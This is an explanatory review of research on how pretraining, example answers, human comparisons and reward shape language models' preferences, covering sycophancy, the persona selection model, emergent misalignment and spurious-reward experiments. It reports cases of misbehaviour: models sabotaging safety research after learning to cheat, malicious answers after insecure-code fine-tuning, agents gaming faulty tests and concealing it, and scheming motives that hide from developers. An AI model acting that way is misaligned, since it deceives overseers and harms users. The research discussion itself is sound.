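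Both successful and failed remedies can mislead about where sycophancy came from. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the SFT model gave way to pushback 12% of the time before it had seen any comparisons, and training on comparisons with reversed labels reduced this to 0.6%. The comparisons thus removed sycophancy that they hadn't caused. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious comparisons from the original data didn't reduce sycophancy, even though DPO on that data had increased it. The signal was spread across so many examples that no small group accounted for the increase.

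Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, just large enough to stop amplification, from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. In the example with a 60% preference for agreement, the penalty is 0.41 and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as often as the reference model. By design, the method leaves in place any sycophancy that came from pretraining or example answers.

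Researchers can also edit a finished model's activations. Gupta and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with following misleading cues and corrected between 7% and 20% of the answers that the cues had made wrong, compared with under 5% for a random direction. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show when in training the direction formed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from some early OLMo 3 checkpoints can make the released model more sycophantic, so at least part of the representation forms early. A base model could still represent sycophancy without being sycophantic, as a novelist can when writing a sycophantic character.

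Some sycophancy also depends on information about the user in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

### What each source contributes

Evidence from the open models suggests that pretraining teaches a model to treat claims in its prompt as evidence and to trust some sources more than others. Example answers probably explain most of the validating tone in personal advice and some of the tendency to back down under pushback. Human comparisons favour agreement only weakly on average, but optimisation can turn this into a strong preference. The choice of reward signals determines whether anything counteracts it. Comparisons between models' answers can also pass on sycophancy that no judge preferred.

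Researchers still disagree about how sycophantic base models are, and the results depend heavily on the test. It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy in SFT data comes from earlier human feedback. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models already trained with preference optimisation wrote much of the SFT data they studied. In their preliminary check, a dataset of human-written Reddit answers activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT data or the comparison data did. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers by people and another on an RLHF-trained assistant's answers to the same prompts.

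## Does post-training only select a character learned in pretraining?

If post-training selects a character that the pretrained model could already simulate, the assistant's preferences may come with that character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in February 2026, names this idea and states it carefully. It does not present the idea as new, and it credits writers who had discussed it since 2022.

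### What the account claims

To predict text about people, a model has to represent what they want. One of the paper's examples is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation requires some model of David's ambitions. The paper argues that the "Assistant" in a chat transcript is another such character.

On their account, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about whether the Assistant is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works as evidence. Training the model to give a certain answer to a prompt adds weight to the hypotheses that made that answer likely and takes it from the others. The result is still a distribution, so a later prompt can shift it further. They recommend predicting an AI assistant's behavior by asking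 what the Assistant, as the trained model represents it, would do.

They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it, which they would describe as learning that the Assistant knows the format. On their view, the Assistant needn't be a single consistent character, and the model may portray it badly or drop it altogether. When users ask some assistants to repeat one word many times, the output eventually turns into something like raw pretraining text. They leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does.

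So even the account's proponents don't think that post-training only selects a persona. They write that it "elicits and refines" one. They consider the stricter view, that fine-tuning only conditions the model's predictions on new evidence, somewhat too strong.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a helpful programmer and 1% to it being a saboteur. When asked for ordinary code, the helpful programmer includes a security hole 2% of the time and the saboteur 40% of the time. A training example with such a hole is then 20 times as likely if the Assistant is a saboteur. It raises the odds of a saboteur from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 17%. A second example raises the odds to 400:99, or 80%.

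Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. The helpful programmer complies 90% of the time and the saboteur 95% of the time. Two such examples multiply the odds of the saboteur by only 1.11, so its probability stays at about 1%. Although the code can be identical in both cases, it is hardly evidence of bad character when the user has asked for it.

This account goes beyond the formula for the optimum of RLHF, which treats each prompt separately and can't predict how training on code changes answers about politics. If the model uses the same hypothesis about the Assistant for every prompt, evidence from code affects all its answers. The prediction depends on which hypotheses are available. A third character who sabotages code but is kind in every other way would explain the training examples just as well as the saboteur, so the prediction holds only if such characters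 start with very little weight.

### Insecure code and its exceptions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

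Developers have turned that exception into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, describes company research in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Asking Claude to cheat during training prevented the sabotage and the desire for domination.

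Inoculation prompting may be a less complete fix than it looks. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests did not detect emergent misalignment after inoculation prompting, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training context. This is consistent with the persona account, because the distribution over Assistants depends on the prompt. But a developer who ran only the general tests would wrongly conclude that the training had taught the model nothing bad about the Assistant.

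Other surprising generalisations fit the same pattern. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38.

### Looking for characters inside the network

If fine-tuning changes the balance between existing characters, traces of them should be visible in the network's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these traces. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions.

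They then trained a sparse autoencoder on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which produced 2.1 million features, each a direction in the network's activations. They compared how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They added each of these directions to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misaligned, and ten stood out. Adding the strongest, named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters.

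Wang and colleagues found the same kind of broad misalignment when they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving incorrect answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This is some of the best evidence for selection, since a reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a set of example answers and could hardly build a detailed character from scratch.

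However, the search was biased towards features from pretraining. The autoencoder was trained on the network's responses to pretraining data, so its 2.1 million features would probably not include one that post-training had created. The experiment shows that old features contribute a great deal to the change in behaviour, but it isn't a fair test of whether new ones do too.

Persona vectors are a simpler tool. Each is a difference between two average activations, like the hedging direction in reward models, and Lambert explains that researchers can compute one from only a description of a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and found that how far fine-tuning moves a model along one of these vectors correlates strongly with how much the model then shows the trait. Prompts that ask for the trait also shift the model's activations along its vector, so training and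 prompting seem to act on a shared representation.

That representation forms during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that the vectors change most in early training and keep changing until the end. Their meaning also changes. For example, the "evil" persona became more sadistic early in its development.

Emotions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotion in base models' activations as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned versions, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. This result shows that post-training didn't create the representation of emotion, but we can't tell from it how often the Assistant will be angry.

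### The Assistant direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant by telling three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role to map the characters. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the default Assistant was almost at the professional end. They defined the Assistant direction as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles.

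To test whether this direction predates post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to", 400 times at each strength. With the direction added, the completions more often described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. They conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

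The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion well. If post-training had created the direction, we wouldn't expect it to produce therapists in a base model. But these base models didn't adopt the helpful professional character by default, and the experiment doesn't show why post-training led to that character.

Post-trained models can also still play other characters. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end of the direction, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. Prompts that told the models to play a harmful character produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases. Preventing activations from falling below the Assistant's usual range reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without a loss of ability.

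Preferences between tasks can change with the character too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) estimated how much Gemma 3 27B favours each of 500 tasks, once with no persona prompt and once under each of 15 personas. Preferences varied across the personas, and the study selected six to cover the range. One set of weights can therefore support several sets of task preferences, as one would expect if preferences belong to characters.

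### Evidence against selection alone

Some of the strongest evidence that post-training does more than select a character comes from Marks and colleagues' own post. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Anthropic's earlier measurements had placed the first among the tasks Claude most prefers and the second among those it least prefers. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

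The researchers repeated this with 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. Claude systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

A pure predictor of text should give heads and tails equal odds for a fair coin, and the missing word is in the user's turn, so the Assistant's character shouldn't affect it. Post-training must therefore have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The paper offers several explanations. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like, or the network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. According to the paper, the result doesn't show which of these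 is right.

In the published example, the dispreferred task is also dangerous, so Claude may simply have learned to avoid any text that leads towards harm. In a similar case from the same paper, Claude always changed the subject when given the beginning of a document on making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in it. Pairing two harmless tasks that Claude likes to different degrees would separate a general preference from this kind of avoidance. The base model's 50% shows that the bias towards one side of the coin came from post-training, but not where the preference between the tasks came from, because a base model continuing this text has no reason to play the Assistant.

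Post-trained networks also contain some features that their base models lack. In one study the authors cite, these made up less than 1% of features. They often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the markers that separate turns in a chat. The authors say nobody yet knows whether such features extend the Assistant persona or represent something learned from scratch. Even a small share could matter a lot, because refusing is among an assistant's most visible preferences. The authors also concede that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods overstate how much is inherited.

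A third difficulty is that researchers dispute whether post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. Marks and colleagues call this very poorly understood and cite results on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. The chess result doesn't refute the persona account, which allows for new abilities, but it weakens one reason for expecting personas to explain nearly everything, namely that post-training adds little.

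Anthropic's other reason is that reusing a character is the easiest way for training to fit the data. A base model has already learned to simulate people who pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances, and post-training mostly trains it to behave like a knowledgeable, decent person in conversation. Training should therefore adapt what is already there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This argument is stronger for conversation than for tasks unlike anything people write about, such as running machinery from raw sensor data. Neural networks can learn to pursue goals without any human characters to copy, since game-playing systems have mastered chess and Go from random starting weights. Anthropic says it is unsure whether the account will still hold as post-training grows.

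Training could even give an assistant a preference that none of its characters has. As a thought experiment, suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to a different personality when it estimates that the user is getting bored. Each personality could be sincere and indifferent to engagement, while the rule for switching between them favours whichever one keeps the user talking. Marks and colleagues call this the router view.

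### Could the account have explained the opposite result?

One reader of the post objected that the persona account could have explained most of its evidence equally well if the results had been the opposite. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If training on such code had left GPT-4o harmless, the account's supporters could have said that the model correctly inferred that a poorly trained programmer wrote it. The reader asked for predictions made before the results are known.

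One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. The model fills in a few lines of a template, and those lines always contain a vulnerability that nobody asked for. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert a command that lets every user of the computer read, change and run a file. He also argued that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. Malicious answers are still a minority after fine-tuning, but the account predicts only that they become more common.

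Both sides are partly right, as adding a careless programmer to the worked example shows. The starting weights are now 90% for the careful programmer, 9% for the careless one and 1% for the saboteur, and the last two leave security holes equally often. The saboteur's weight can rise tenfold but never above 10%, however many examples the model sees, because nothing in the code distinguishes malice from carelessness. The account therefore predicts the direction of the change fairly firmly, as long as saboteurs write such code more often than the average programmer. It gives almost no indication of the size, which depends on starting weights that no one has measured. The reader accepted that the archaic bird names were harder to explain away, since few modern writers use them.

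### Tests since February 2026

Nadaf ran a test for which two explanations of misalignment predict opposite results. If the model treats bad training data as evidence about its author, then bad advice spread over several subjects should produce more general misalignment than the same amount on one subject, because it is stronger evidence of a bad character. If misalignment is a by-product of adjusting the weights for a narrow task, spreading the data over more subjects should reduce it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects increased misalignment by more than merging separately trained models or adding variety alone could explain.

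He also tested whether the effect works through a representation of character the model already had. Before any harmful training, he had the model read identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the change of speaker. The differences for medicine, code and two other subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. When he added the shared directions to the model without harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

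Two of his other results fit the account less well. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked learning in general rather than only the generalisation of that behaviour. And after training on insecure code framed as teaching material, the model gave at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) as after training on insecure code without that framing (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Nadaf studied only one model, which its developer had already instruction-tuned, so he leaves open whether the shared directions come from pretraining.

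If fine-tuning only made a darker Assistant character more likely, the model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by having models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 people. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and others fine-tuned on secure code.

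After training on insecure code, GPT-4o played its characters much more crudely, choosing the lowest or highest point of the scale in 73% of answers, up from 19%. Across four model families, the same character's answers to the same question also became far less consistent. General knowledge and the ability to follow simple instructions held up. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, so any narrow fine-tuning seems to degrade the characters, and harmful data seems to degrade them more. These results count against reweighting as the full explanation. A malicious Assistant influencing the other roles might explain part of the change, but it would not obviously make a character contradict itself from one attempt to the next.

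Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked which pretraining text the harmful characters come from. They applied OpenAI's method of searching for features to four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Amplifying it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most strongly, and found fan-site pages about villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces.

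Fine-tuning on these documents, however, did not reliably make the models misaligned, even when the researchers paired each document with a suitable user prompt. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced misalignment in about 10% of answers, with far less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents had a smaller effect.

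Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant's role, and that text written in the style of an assistant does this efficiently. Human prose may instead train the model to treat the text as a web page. If so, the form of the training data determines whether the model treats it as evidence about the Assistant. On a simple reading of the persona account, by contrast, a villain's speech in the Assistant's turn should be strong evidence that the Assistant is a villain, whatever its form. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of a model's phrasing. They also used a public collection of web text as a stand-in for the models' pretraining data, so they can't conclude that these documents shaped the features.

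### What supplies the evidence?

Even if every trait of an assistant already existed in some character learned in pretraining, the choice of character would still depend on the example answers, comparisons and reward used in post-training. The persona account therefore describes how these sources act on the model and is not an alternative to them.

The rule for the odds between two stances also applies to personas, so reward can shift the odds between characters as evidence would. Suppose a base model plays a flatterer 10% of the time and a candid adviser the other 90%, and every flattering answer scores 1 point higher than a candid one. At the optimum, the flatterer's share rises to 23% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 0.2.

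The starting model matters more under some kinds of training than others. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had received no safety training. Fine-tuning on bad example answers made both misaligned to a similar degree, but after reinforcement learning the versions without safety training were much more misaligned than the ordinary models. They think this is because reinforcement learning works on answers the model itself produces, so its initial behaviour has more influence.

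Personas also make it harder to say where a preference comes from, because a model that takes on one trait of a persona may take on others. If judges slightly prefer flattering answers, the model may also start avoiding bad news, as flatterers do in its pretraining text, even though no comparison involved bad news. Replacing the comparisons would remove the new habit, and so would pretraining on text in which flatterers are blunt about bad news. Tice and colleagues' experiment made the second kind of change, varying the stories about AI systems in the pretraining text while keeping the post-training data the same.

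The idea that post-training selects a character does little to explain some preferences. LMArena's visitors strongly favour headings, lists and bold text, and a model trained on their votes will probably use more of this formatting. The votes explain the habit well enough on their own, and it is weak evidence about which character the Assistant is, because many kinds of character could write that way.

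## Can selection by reward alone explain a model's preferences?

Human votes can explain a model's habit of using headings and lists, but reward alone can't explain every preference. Several different motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a model doesn't necessarily prefer whatever earned reward. Reward can also act only on what a model already does or can reach in small steps, so a full explanation has to include where those starting behaviours came from.

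### How reward selects patterns of computation

The behavioural selection model, which dates from December 2025, gives a general account of selection among cognitive patterns. These are computations inside the network that affect the language model's behaviour, sometimes only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is how much the language model's actions depend on it. Researchers could in principle measure this as the KL divergence between the action probabilities with the pattern active and with it disabled. A pattern is selected when it gains influence because of the behaviour it causes.

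Some patterns are motivations, meaning they favour actions that the network predicts will lead to a particular outcome. The outcome can be as small as closing an open bracket. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network has separate parts for beliefs and aims.

The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten tests, one of them faulty, and that the reward model gives up to 5 points. An agent that aims only to write correct code passes nine tests and loses a point from the reward model for admitting that one test fails, so it earns 13. An agent that satisfies the faulty test and keeps quiet about it earns 15. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to the higher reward more than those that led to the lower one. A flawed reward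 therefore puts the motive the developer intended at a disadvantage.

Training can strengthen a motive even if the outcome it aims at has no effect on reward. Imagine an agent that aims to increase the reward figure stored in a log file. If it can edit the file, doing so doesn't change the actual reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best option is to pass more tests, which raises both the logged figure and the actual reward. Whether training selects this motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

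### Motives that earn the same reward

An agent could earn the maximum of 15 points on every task for different reasons. It might aim at reward itself, or at keeping its influence over how the deployed model behaves. It might want something that this influence would help it get later, such as a world with more paperclips, and seek high scores as a means to that end, which safety researchers call scheming. Or it might have no overall aim, only several narrower ones, such as making failing tests pass and writing explanations that reward models score highly. Since all of these agents earn the maximum, reward alone gives no reason to expect one over another.

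Their behaviour could still differ after training. Suppose developers openly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that seeks reward accepts, while one that seeks influence declines because accepting would probably lead the developers to retrain it. An agent with a patchwork of narrow aims could do either, depending on what those aims are.

The problem also arises for ordinary preferences. Suppose judges favour balanced answers on immigration. An assistant might learn to give them because it avoids taking sides on anything, or because it predicts what its judges want to hear. Comparisons about immigration can't distinguish these two assistants, but the two may respond very differently to a user who wants praise for a bad poem. The formula for the optimum of RLHF treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't show how training on immigration questions would affect the response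 to the poem.

For this reason, the behavioural selection model adds priors, which are all the factors other than rewarded behaviour that make some motives more likely than others. One source is pretraining. After reinforcement learning, current models still behave much like their pretrained versions, partly because they never tried some strategies that would have scored well. The network itself also matters. A single general aim might take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of narrow habits, but the habits are probably faster to compute than reasoning from a distant goal. There are also far more possible distant goals than ways of following instructions, which makes training more likely to find one. These priors favour different motives, and nobody has measured how strong they are.

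The order of events may matter too, because a model that loses reward for trying a trick early in training may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Developers select again when they test models and decide which to release. This removes models that reveal unwanted motives but can favour models that hide them.

The behavioural selection model doesn't support the claim that selection by reward alone explains a model's preferences. A motive that fits the reward perfectly can still be unlikely if its prior probability is low, as in Bayesian inference, and a motive that fits slightly worse can persist if training stops early.

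### Does reward become the goal?

People often say that reinforcement learning teaches a model to maximise reward, which suggests that the trained model wants reward. The simplest update rule shows why this doesn't follow:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(answer)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more probable. The reward determines only how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The network never receives the reward as an input, so it can learn from rewards without representing them.

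A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to seek out rubbish without valuing the reward. Each update strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these probably concern rubbish and bins. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the same training could produce a robot that carries rubbish to red things.

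*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, describes a dispute over how far this argument applies. Alex Turner argued that reward becomes a model's target only under narrow conditions, and the writer gwern replied that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. They partly have different algorithms in mind. A game-playing program that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward aims at reward in a clear sense. An assistant trained with PPO does no such search when it answers a user. Best-of-n sampling does search for a high-scoring answer every time, but the search happens in the software around the network.

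Language models also differ from the robot in having read about reinforcement learning before they undergo it, which makes reward-seeking more plausible. Computations about reward may already be active when an answer scores well, and training can then strengthen them. Coding models do exploit flaws in the tests that score their code, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into a program, but any of the motives above could lead to this behaviour.

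### Where the candidates and the standard come from

Selection requires a pool of variants and a criterion for choosing among them. In RLHF, the pool consists of the answers the starting model gives, which depend on pretraining and the example answers. The criterion comes from the human comparisons through the reward model, which has a pretrained network of its own. Saying that reward selected a preference therefore doesn't explain why the model produced the behaviour at all or why the behaviour scored well. Explaining that still requires an account of pretraining, the example answers, the human comparisons and the reward model.

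Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. Beforehand, they fine-tuned some copies to make the quotation more likely and others to make it almost impossible. When only the complete quotation earned reward, the first group learned quickly and the second learned nothing. Without this fine-tuning, a model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation made little progress for about 40 steps before learning it, and a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. These models differed in more than their starting probabilities, so the fine-tuned copies are a better test of how the starting probability affects learning.

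The result changed when the reward gave partial credit. Clay and colleagues scored each answer by its edit distance from the quotation, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. With a reward like this, reinforcement learning can teach a model to give an answer that it had almost no chance of producing at the start. Training makes each small improvement more common, and later answers build on it.

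Reward models also give graded scores, so RLHF isn't limited to picking from answers the starting model would already have given. In principle, it could lead an assistant step by step to a way of answering that its base model would almost never have used. However, edit distance was a good guide because the researchers already knew the target. A reward model fitted to noisy comparisons may favor changes in different directions at different steps. When RLHF does produce something new, its content comes from the reward criterion, so the explanation has to include the comparisons and whatever the reward model took from its own pretraining.

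### The comparison with natural selection

People who explain preferences by selection often appeal to evolution, and the mathematics is similar. In the simplest model of natural selection, a variant's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. The formula for the optimum of RLHF has the same form, with e^(r/β) as the fitness of an answer.

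Suppose the tea and coffee in the example were organisms, and tea had e (about 2.7) times the fitness of coffee. One generation would reduce coffee from 90% to 77%, and five would reduce it to 6%, the same results as training to the optimum at β = 1 and β = 0.2. In general, the optimum is equivalent to 1/β generations of selection without mutation. The KL penalty limits the number of generations, whereas natural selection would continue until coffee had almost disappeared.

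The two processes differ greatly in how much of the result selection explains. In evolution, mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, so the match between an organism and its surroundings has to come from selection. In a 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay estimated how fast a species can gain information through selection. If mutation is the only source of variation, the species gains at most about one bit per generation. If sexual reproduction also mixes genes, the gain can be around the square root of the genome's size in bits, so a genome of 100 million bits could gain about 10,000 bits in a generation. Over millions of generations, selection can supply an enormous amount of information about what works.

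The variants that RLHF selects among already contain a great deal of information from pretraining. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, or about 37 gigabytes at one bit per token. That is roughly half a million times what InstructGPT's rankings could have contained. The network doesn't retain all of it, but even a small fraction would far exceed the information in the rankings. RLHF is therefore closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. A breeder's choices explain why some dogs have short legs, but most of a dog's traits were there before the breeder started.

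Defenders of the analogy with evolution use it mainly to show that selecting for something doesn't produce creatures that aim at it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people enjoy sweet food and use contraception. By the same reasoning, a model selected for pleasing judges may end up valuing something that correlated with their approval, such as a confident tone.

Critics of the comparison with evolution answer that evolution changes genomes, which build brains that then learn from experience, while training changes the network's own connections. On this view, training is more like a person's learning during life, and evolution's failure to make people value their genes is weak evidence about language models. This is a good reason not to base forecasts on evolution alone. But a person's learning doesn't show that reward becomes the goal either, since people come to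 care about friends and hobbies as well as the pleasure they bring.

Unlike random mutation, gradient training also calculates a useful direction of change for every weight at once. This difference matters more in supervised fine-tuning, where each token of an example answer specifies what the model should have written. In reinforcement learning, the whole answer typically gets one number, and the direction of the update comes from the model's own answer. Reinforcement learning is the stage most like natural selection because the reward supplies so little information at a time. Even there, patterns in a single network don't compete like organisms, since two patterns that contributed to the same answer can both gain influence.

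### Training with random rewards

If reward were the whole explanation, a model trained with random rewards should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Spurious Rewards*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally uses no reward model, because a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers replaced the correct rewards with increasingly bad ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics that initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

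| What earned reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

The same random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28% of the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the actual gain. Just making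 the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points. Most of the Llama and OLMo models never wrote code, and in the OLMo version that did so regularly, answers with code were less accurate.

It is harder to explain why random rewards strengthen a habit at all, since on average they raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule in GRPO and PPO that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than about 20% of its previous value. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore restricts some of the random increases for rare tokens and none for very common ones, which favours what the model already does.

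Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen's tokens, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. They argue that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so rewards assigned by coin toss reinforce fewer mistakes. But by their formula, random rewards do damage that, on average, exactly cancels the benefit correct rewards would have brought, whatever the model's accuracy, so the expected benefit is zero for strong and weak models alike. Their argument helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

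Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model did so for any problem in a newer set. When the researchers trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards helped reliably. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly treats the effect as a switch from general reasoning to memorised answers.

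Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much worse with the official chat format than without it, so some of the apparent learning was only the model adjusting to the format. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains from random rewards don't necessarily reflect real improvements in ability.

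Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo 2 7B. One came from the end of the model's main pretraining. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a selected mixture that included task-focused material. The researchers gave both versions the same answers with the same random rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times.

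| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

This test swaps only the pretrained model and holds the answers and rewards fixed, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The best runs show very large gains, but identifying them requires the correct answers, which reintroduces the information that the random rewards left out. The mean gain is a fairer measure, but it is unstable. In a larger set of experiments where each version generated its own answers, the mean gain across twelve late checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points.

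Correct rewards raised the earlier version's accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. The reward criterion can therefore make a large difference even when the starting model performs badly.

The prompts also matter. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, and accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can help a model that already tends to answer correctly if it is trained on a narrow set of prompts, but that a broad set makes its output more random and damages its abilities.

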